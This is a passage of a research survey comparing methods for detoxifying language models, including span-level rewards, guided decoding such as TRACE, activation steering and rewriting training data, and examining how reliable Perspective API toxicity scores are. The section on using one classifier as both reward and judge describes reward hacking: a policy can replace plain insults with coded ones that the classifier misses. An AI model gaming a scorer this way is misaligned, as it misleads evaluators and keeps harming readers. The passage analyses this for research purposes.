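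The larger experiments used chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. They counted an output as bad if a general reward model gave it a very low score, so the results aren't specific to toxicity. RePULSe offered a better trade-off between average reward and the frequency of bad outputs. It needs about twice the computation per step, so the researchers gave it half as many policy updates. They warn that the advantage depends on training for long enough. With a lighter KL penalty, RePULSe fell well behind ordinary methods that had twice as many updates.

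RePULSe is compatible with span-level rewards, because it changes which outputs are used in training, while span-level rewards change which parts of those outputs are penalized. *Quark*, the 2022 method whose scores appeared beside those of RELC and TOLE, also assigns rewards to whole outputs. It sorts sampled outputs into bands by reward, puts a token naming the band in front of each output, and trains the model to write text that matches the band. When the trained model is used, the software supplies the token for the highest-reward band.

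### Changing token probabilities during generation

Guided decoding leaves the model's parameters alone and adjusts its token probabilities as it writes. The underlying formula multiplies each token's original probability by the probability that the finished text will be non-toxic if that token comes next, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. TOLE derives its reward from the same formula. For example, "idiot" might have a probability of 0.10 after "The driver is an", and the finished text might have a 30% chance of being non-toxic if "idiot" comes next and a 90% chance if another token does. The new probability of "idiot" would then be 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.81), or about 3.6%.

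The two classic methods approximate this with extra language models. GeDi trains a smaller model to write text with or without a chosen attribute, and uses Bayes' rule to turn its predictions into weights. DExperts compares the predictions of a non-toxic "expert" and a toxic "anti-expert". Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, give the formula for the version with only an anti-expert, which scores each token as

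(1 + β) log p_base − β log p_toxic

With β = 1, if the base model gives two words a probability of 0.10 each, and the toxic model gives the first 0.40 and the second 0.10, the first word becomes a quarter as likely as the second.

*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) estimates the chance of a non-toxic ending without training a large model to guide generation. Calculating this chance exactly for GPT-2 would require summing over every possible continuation. TRACE therefore replaces GPT-2 in this step with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model in which each token depends only on a hidden state and each state only on the one before. TRACE's toxicity classifier gives every word in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1, and multiplies the weights of a text's words to score how non-toxic the text is.

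These simplifications make the sum manageable. Let E_t(z) be the expected product of the weights of all tokens after position t if the hidden state there is z. It follows from the value one position later:

E_t(z) = Σ_z′ p(z′ | z) · [ Σ_v p(v | z′) w(v) ] · E_t+1(z′)

where v runs over the vocabulary and z′ over the possible next states. The program starts at the end of the text, where E is 1, works backwards once, and reuses the results for every output.

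On RealToxicityPrompts, TRACE reduced GPT-2 large's average maximum toxicity from 0.385 to 0.187, while perplexity rose from 25.57 to 27.51. A stronger setting reduced toxicity to 0.163, with a perplexity of 29.83. Most of the paper's scores for other methods come from earlier work, but Weng and colleagues trained DPO themselves on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, where it reduced toxicity from 0.359 to 0.222. TRACE reduced it to 0.189 and kept the share of distinct two-word sequences at 0.86, against 0.74 with DPO. DPO's text still got a slightly higher fluency rating from a language model judge, so less varied text isn't necessarily worse to read.

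This classifier works surprisingly well given how crude it is. A product of word weights can't distinguish a quoted insult from a sincere one or detect a stereotype expressed in harmless words. The paper confirms that neural classifiers match the original toxicity scores more closely. TRACE's success may mean that looking ahead matters more than judging subtle cases, or that the prompts and Perspective mostly test for offensive words.

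A successor to TRACE, described in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses GPT-2's internal representation of the text to estimate the hidden state. It improved only slightly on TRACE, from 0.163 to 0.152. But on continuations of 1,000 tokens, it cut toxicity from 0.369 to 0.156 with almost no change in perplexity. Most of the training experiments described so far used outputs of 20 to 50 tokens, so this result is useful evidence that a method can remain effective on longer text.

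### Steering the model's internal activations

A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a language model's internal activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, fed a list of profane and derogatory terms through existing autoencoders for GPT-2 small and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and kept the three to eight relevant features in each layer they studied. During generation they subtracted a feature's direction from the activations in one of three ways:

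- at every token, whatever the text;
- at every token, but only if some token in the text activates a toxic feature;
- only at the tokens that activate a toxic feature.

The third way is a kind of span-level intervention that uses the model's own features to locate the span. It was less effective than the second on GPT-2, leaving toxicity 0.05 to 0.12 higher. On Gemma, token-level steering did best in layer 20, but steering the whole text did better in layer 10.

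Strong steering at every token brought GPT-2's toxicity close to zero, but the low score is meaningless because nearly all of the text became incoherent. Gemma's toxicity fell to 0.11 at the highest steering strength, lower than with any other method in the test, including DPO, while its fluency stayed about the same. Goyal and colleagues suggest that Gemma's larger size or different type of autoencoder may explain the difference between the models.

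Toxicity after steering was 0.062 higher on average with an autoencoder of about 65,000 features than with one of 16,000, because the broad toxic feature had split into several narrow ones. Steering with all the narrow features together reduced the difference to 0.01.

Steering can also target attention heads. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the heads that cause toxic text, and reports up to 5.34% more toxicity reduction than competing methods.

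Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, adjust the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens. Their program adds random noise to the embeddings, generates a continuation for each noisy version, and scores each continuation for toxicity. It then moves the embeddings in the direction that lowered the score and stops once toxicity is below 0.5, usually within three rounds. Unlike nine of the 13 earlier methods they list, this one needs no extra trained component. However, the user has to wait while the model generates many continuations that the program discards.

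### Rewriting toxic spans in the training text

A model learns toxic language from its training text, so another option is to clean that text. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called HSPD, which doesn't require anyone to mark spans by hand. HSPD fine-tunes a small language model on hate speech. A larger model then rewrites each toxic text, and at every step HSPD lowers the scores of tokens that the hate-speech model rates as more likely than the larger model does. The further apart the two models' predictions are, the more tokens it lowers and the stronger the effect. It produces several rewrites and keeps the one with the best combination of low toxicity and similar meaning.

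Training GPT-2 XL on the rewritten text cut the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among 25 from 54% to 18%. (The abstract describes a fall from 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is the score of the best competing methods.) Without the token-by-token comparison, when the larger model rewrote the texts with instructions alone, the share fell only to 48%.

Writing quality fell substantially. Perplexity rose from 17.53 to 21.45, and the share of distinct two-word sequences roughly halved, from 0.43 to 0.22. With Llama 2, perplexity rose from 7.46 to 18.42.

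Shao and colleagues' experiment doesn't test whether their method removes toxicity at its source, although they present it that way. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on rewritten hate speech after it had already learned from its original corpus. Testing whether a model trained only on cleaned text would be less toxic would be much more expensive.

*UniDetox* also fine-tunes on synthetic text but doesn't rewrite anything. It samples text to which GPT-2 XL assigns a much higher probability than a toxic version of GPT-2 XL does. Fine-tuning other models on the same text also makes them less toxic. In tests by Shao and colleagues, it cut the share of prompts for which Llama 2 produced a toxic continuation from 59% to 28%. Perplexity fell slightly, but the variety of two-word sequences fell by about half.

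### What does each method cost?

The methods differ most in when someone has to pay for them:

| Method | Cost in training | Extra cost at use | Effect on fluency in its own tests | Human span labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level rewards with PPO | 22 hours on two GPUs for GPT-2 large, plus a classifier call per sentence | None | Perplexity up 2% | No |
| Improvement chains | 277 marked answers, rewrites and fine-tuning | None | Not measured separately | Yes |
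| Training with Annotations | About 30,000 marked translations per language pair and fine-tuning | None | Not measured separately | Yes |
| RePULSe | About twice the computation per step | None | Not measured separately | No |
| TRACE | One-time imitation of the language model, then about 10 seconds for each new attribute | About 10% more time | Perplexity up 8% to 17% | No |
| Feature steering | None if a suitable autoencoder exists | A small calculation per token | From little change (Gemma) to incoherence (GPT-2) | No |
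| HSPD | Several rewrites of each text, then fine-tuning | None | Perplexity up 22% on GPT-2 XL, variety halved | No |

Older forms of guided decoding are much slower than TRACE. Weng and colleagues report that GeDi and DExperts take two to three times the normal generation time, and that some other methods take 15 to 40 times. A company that generates billions of outputs may prefer to do the extra computation once, during training, while someone who wants to try several definitions of toxicity may prefer a classifier that trains in ten seconds.

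Guided decoding and steering also leave the model's parameters unchanged, so anyone with a copy of them can switch the protection off. These methods therefore suit a company that runs the model itself better than one that releases it for download. Training changes the parameters, so it is harder to reverse, though further fine-tuning may still bring the toxicity back.

Only improvement chains and Training with Annotations need people to mark spans, and the experiments above include no published toxicity result for either. A direct test would use one set of marked toxic outputs in three ways: to train a reward model for PPO, to produce rewrites for preference pairs, and to penalise the spans directly. If the simpler methods matched PPO, there would be little reason to spend the extra resources PPO needs. I expect PPO to do better in long training runs, because the model may have stopped making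 the mistakes that a fixed set of marks describes.

### What do large developers do?

It is unclear whether any large developer trains its current models with a span-level toxicity reward. Microsoft researchers helped write the paper on improvement chains, and Google researchers wrote most of the paper on Training with Annotations. But the experiments in both papers used small models and did not address toxicity.

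Alibaba's Qwen team comes closest to using span-level rewards. Its token-by-token harm classifier would make such a reward fairly easy to calculate, but the team's 2025 report describes training with a reward for complete answers.

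## How far can the toxicity scores be trusted?

Perspective's scores agree with human judgement on average, so a large drop usually means a model has become less toxic. The scores are less reliable for comparing models that already rarely produce toxic text, and scores from different papers often can't be compared.

### When one classifier is both reward and judge

A policy trained on a classifier's score can get a higher reward by writing less toxic text or by writing toxic text that the classifier misses. If the evaluation uses the same classifier, both count as improvement.

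Suppose a model writes a plain insult in 10% of its outputs and a coded insult in another 10%. Readers find both kinds equally toxic, but Perspective scores plain insults 0.70, coded ones 0.10 and everything else 0, so the average score is 0.08. If training replaces every plain insult with a coded one, the average falls by 75%, to 0.02, even though 20% of the outputs still contain an insult.

*Toxic Bias* (2023) describes earlier research that found such gaps, in which rewriting messages with well-known antisemitic codes substantially lowered their Perspective scores. PPO could find similar wordings by trial and error, although the KL penalty discourages any that the original model rarely used. If Perspective instead scores a harmless word as toxic, the policy learns to avoid it, and this also counts as progress in the evaluation.

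Wu and colleagues used Perspective both as the reward and to evaluate the results, as did Cao and colleagues for RELC. The problem is milder for TRACE, the guided decoding method, because Weng and colleagues used Perspective scores only to fit its word weights before testing it with Perspective.

Two results suggest that this overlap doesn't fully explain the gains from finer rewards. GPT-2 trained on GPT-3.5's marks alone scored better on Perspective than GPT-2 trained on Perspective's whole-output score. TOLE also did well on Perspective after training with a different classifier. But Li and colleagues warn that a policy may find shortcuts when the scorer is too simple.

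### Do people agree with Perspective?

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared Perspective with human raters before and after detoxification. They took a 1.4-billion-parameter model and tried three methods, alone and together:

- removing documents with high Perspective scores from the training data;
- generating up to four continuations and keeping one that a separate classifier rated as clean;
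- PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal activations as it writes.

The strongest combinations cut the share of non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 44% to 1%. At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per setting.

Human toxicity ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the improvement was real. But after strong detoxification, raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Many of these false alarms mentioned an identity. With the strictest data filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

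Some of this follows from Bayes' rule. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. If the scores are accurate on that dataset, texts scoring 0.9 include nine toxic ones for every harmless one. If only 10% of a model's outputs are toxic, the odds that an output with the same score is toxic become 9 × 10/90 = 1, so half of these outputs are toxic. If training cuts the toxic share to 1%, the odds fall to 9 × 1/99 = 0.09, and only about 8% of them are toxic, even though the classifier distinguishes toxic from harmless texts as well as before.

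False alarms in the toxicity scores matter for a comparison such as 0.130 against 0.081 in the GPT-2 experiment, because both models already produce fairly little toxic text. Average maximum toxicity makes the problem worse because it uses the highest of several scores, so it tends to pick up false alarms.

Toxicity scores are also less reliable for short outputs. Welbl and colleagues point out that stopping after 20 tokens can cut a harmless word down to "ass". Perspective's scores tended to match the raters' judgments more closely on longer continuations.

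The study provides less evidence about toxicity that Perspective misses, because the researchers picked more high-scoring texts for rating. The raters also disagreed with one another fairly often (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48).

Weng and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a second judge of toxicity, asking it to rate sets of 25 continuations from 1 (toxic) to 5 (non-toxic). The untrained Gemma model averaged 4.39, the version trained with DPO 4.65, and TRACE 4.69. Perspective's scores gave the same ranking, but GPT-4o-mini's averages for DPO and TRACE differed by only 0.04.

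No one appears to have published a check of this kind for sentence-level toxicity rewards. For RELC, people rated only the summaries.

### How retraining changed the scores

Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years without giving users version numbers or a full record of changes. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts.

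The number of RealToxicityPrompts prompts counted as toxic fell from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676 in February 2023, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for a sentence about an Indonesian football club fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Another 232 prompts were newly counted as toxic, including several with unusual compound swear words. The later scores are probably more accurate, but they can't be compared with the earlier ones.

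Retraining the toxicity scorer can also change which model looks better. HELM, a Stanford benchmark, adds models over time and keeps their old scores. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models when the benchmark was only about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank, including an OpenAI model that moved from 35th to 23rd.

### Why does the same baseline have different scores?

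Retraining the classifier is one of several reasons papers report different toxicity scores for the same baseline. The table uses average maximum toxicity throughout. DAPT fine-tunes a model on non-toxic text.

| What differs | Model | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of Perspective, same text | GeDi | 0.363 | 0.24 |
| Version of Perspective, same text | DAPT | 0.428 | 0.27 |
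| Version of Perspective, same text | PPLM | 0.520 | 0.38 |
| Mainly the version of Perspective | Untrained GPT-2 large | 0.527 | 0.385 |
| Mainly 25 outputs of 20 tokens or 4 of up to 48 | Untrained GPT-2 large | 0.385 | 0.192 |
| Toxic or non-toxic prompts | Untrained GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Who trained the baseline | PPO | 0.218 | 0.288 |
| Who trained the baseline | Quark | 0.196 | 0.237 |

The first three rows show the effect of changing only the classifier. In *Goodtriever*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) rescored text that other researchers had released, and the scores fell by 27% to 37%. They also report a score of 0.39 for untrained GPT-2 large, close to the 0.385 that Weng and colleagues report. Both papers use 25 continuations and the same 10,000 non-toxic prompts as the older work that gave 0.527, so the classifier probably explains most of the gap between the older score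 and the two newer ones.

Wu and colleagues' figure of 0.192 dates from 2023, after much of the change had occurred, so it is fairer to compare it with 0.385. The number of outputs probably explains most of the remaining difference.

The PPO and Quark figures differ for another reason. Cao and colleagues copied theirs from the 2022 *Quark* paper, while Li and colleagues trained both baselines themselves. Perspective's retraining should have made Li and colleagues' scores lower, but they are higher. The two sets of baselines may have been trained with different reward classifiers, or one set may have been tuned more carefully.

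HELM uses yet another protocol. It generates five continuations per prompt and uses Perspective's score for the first section of a text, whereas most other work uses the score for the whole text.

Mixing old and new scores can make detoxification methods appear to increase toxicity. Weng and colleagues list their new score for untrained GPT-2 (0.385) beside old scores for two such methods, DAPT (0.428) and PPLM (0.520), and Yidou-Weng and colleagues repeat these figures. When the text is rescored, DAPT is clearly less toxic than untrained GPT-2, and PPLM is about equal to it.

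Mixing scores from older and newer classifiers also affects TRACE's ranking. If PPO's 0.218 fell by 27% to 37% under the newer classifier, it would be between 0.14 and 0.16, below TRACE's 0.187. Comparing TRACE with DPO is safer, because Weng and colleagues trained the DPO model themselves. On GPT-2 large, DPO scored 0.180, between TRACE's ordinary setting (0.187) and its stronger one (0.163).

RELC's lead over PPO on GPT-2 is doubtful for the same reason. Its score of 0.133 is 39% below the copied PPO figure, and retraining alone lowered other scores by almost as much. RELC used gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so Cao and colleagues must have scored RELC's outputs after the change. The Llama 2 comparison doesn't have this problem. The comparison between whole-output and sentence-level rewards is also more reliable, since Wu and colleagues ran both and presumably scored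 them at about the same time.

### Using the scores for more than they measure

*Bye Bye Perspective API*, the 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues, covers 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Sixty-one of them used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training data. When researchers use Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to evaluate that model, the evaluation can't show what the filter wrongly removed.

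The review also finds that many studies claimed more than the tool could support. For example, some researchers used toxicity scores to measure political incivility. In a 2025 study of tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's F1 against human judgements of incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold. Detoxification researchers would make an equivalent mistake if they called a model safe because its Perspective score fell.

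Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, about 90 words or 120 tokens, and its documentation didn't mention this limit. With sentence-level rewards, any sentence after that point would leave the score unchanged and earn a reward of zero, even if it contained an insult. The 48-token outputs in the GPT-2 experiment were too short to be affected, but 300-token outputs would have been.

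### What happens when Perspective closes?

The service will shut down after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February and isn't directly helping users move to another tool. From January 2027, nobody will be able to repeat the GPT-2 experiment with its original reward or test a new model with the experiment's original toxicity scorer.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The release contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets. Researchers can't use the stored scores to evaluate a new model's outputs, but they can run a replacement for Perspective on the same texts and compare its scores with Perspective's.

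There are several candidates to take over:

- **Detoxify** is the most widely used open alternative. Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions, so it is probably the closest match. It covers seven languages against Perspective's 18, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent.
- **Llama Guard and ShieldGemma** have downloadable weights and take a written policy as part of the input. A researcher could define toxicity precisely or explain that quoted insults are acceptable, but would have to publish the exact policy along with the results.
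- **OpenAI's moderation service** is free but not open. OpenAI can change the model behind it, so it would recreate the problem that researchers had with Perspective.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both proper versioning and a clear definition of what it measures. Perspective performed poorly on real-world data but still outperformed academic hate speech models, so a replacement would not necessarily be better.

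An open classifier is more practical for sentence-level rewards because it can run on the same machine as the policy, so scoring every sentence no longer takes hundreds of thousands of calls to an outside service. Its version also stays fixed. A new experiment could use Detoxify for the reward and a guard model for the evaluation, with human ratings of a sample from each run. The experiment should also relabel the prompts, because RealToxicityPrompts used Perspective's 2020 scores to split them into toxic and non-toxic.

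### Unequal effects on dialects and groups

Detoxification can make a model worse at writing in minority dialects or about minority groups. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four methods on GPT-2 medium: DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and filtering finished outputs. They used non-toxic tweets in African-American English, versions of those tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and tweets that mention minority identities.

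PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mention identities. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English, and GeDi at its strongest setting raised that ratio to almost 400. Crowd workers judged all the detoxified models less toxic than the original, but the models' continuations were less relevant and less fluent when the prompt was in African-American English.

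Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the toxicity data. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for rudeness, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so classifiers learn to associate toxicity with the dialect and with the names of minority groups.

Welbl and colleagues found similar effects after filtering training data. The model became worse at predicting text about every group they tested, with a larger decline for women than for men and the largest for Hispanic Americans. They also had the filtered model continue tweets in both dialects. Perspective rated at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the White-Aligned ones. Human raters gave average scores of 0.02 and 0.04, which is not a clear difference given the small samples. At least part of the gap between dialects therefore seems to come from Perspective rather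 than from the continuations.

An overall fluency score can hide even severe damage to one group. Welbl and colleagues show that if every text has at least a probability ε of passing a filter, filtering raises the average loss per token by at most

−(ln ε) / n

where n is the length of the text in tokens. Suppose a filter lets through only 1% of texts about women and all other texts. For texts of 100 tokens, the loss rises by at most 0.046, which is less than 5% in perplexity. Span-level experiments usually measure the perplexity of the model's own outputs, which wouldn't show that the model had stopped writing about a group.

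More recent studies suggest that the classifiers still have these biases. *Toxic Bias* found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Perspective missed much of the hate against marginalised groups, so it can penalise a group's own speech while overlooking attacks on the group. *SLAyiNG*, the 2025 study of queer slang, found that two other classifiers made similar mistakes with reclaimed slurs. In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues add that outsiders can measure such disparities but not explain them, because Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were.

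These studies tested classifiers, not the language models that people train with them. It is unclear whether anyone has measured how span-level toxicity rewards affect minority dialects.

### Do span-level rewards make the bias worse?

Span-level rewards could make the bias worse because they penalise a wrongly flagged word more directly. Suppose Perspective's score rises by 0.25 whenever a harmless sentence contains the word "gay". A whole-output reward applies that penalty at the last token, mixed with the effects of everything else in the text, and a short training run may end before the policy has learned to avoid the word. A score-change reward applies the penalty at the end of the sentence, and a token-level reward applies it at the word itself, so the policy could learn to avoid the harmless word sooner.

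In theory, the whole-output and score-change rewards lead to the same final policy if the KL penalty is the same, but the GPT-2 experiment used a β of 0.3 for the whole-output reward and 0.1 for the sentence-level reward. At 0.3, the best policy would make the harmless sentence 43% as likely as before, relative to a sentence that Perspective doesn't penalize. At 0.1, it would be 8% as likely. RELC could make the sentence even less likely, because a critic that wrongly marks the word adds a second penalty to Perspective's.

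However, errors are easier to find and correct when the penalties fall on specific words. A researcher could sort words by their average penalty over a few thousand outputs. If "gay" appeared near "idiot", the mistake would be obvious. With RELC, the researcher could then add a harmless use of "gay" to the critic's worked examples, without retraining the critic.

This works less well for dialect. African-American English has distinctive grammar and spelling as well as vocabulary, so the penalty may be spread thinly over the whole text, with no single word to correct. Exempting identity words can also leave insults such as "that's so gay" unpenalized. Researchers can find some errors without span-level rewards. Welbl and colleagues noticed the problem with "gay" by reading outputs with high toxicity scores.

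The benefit depends on someone checking the penalties, and none of the span-level toxicity experiments described here reports such a check. Since the harm occurs without one, these rewards have, on balance, probably made the bias slightly worse so far. To test this, researchers could train one model with each reward at the same β, count how often each model uses identity words in harmless sentences, and ask speakers of the affected dialects to rate the continuations.
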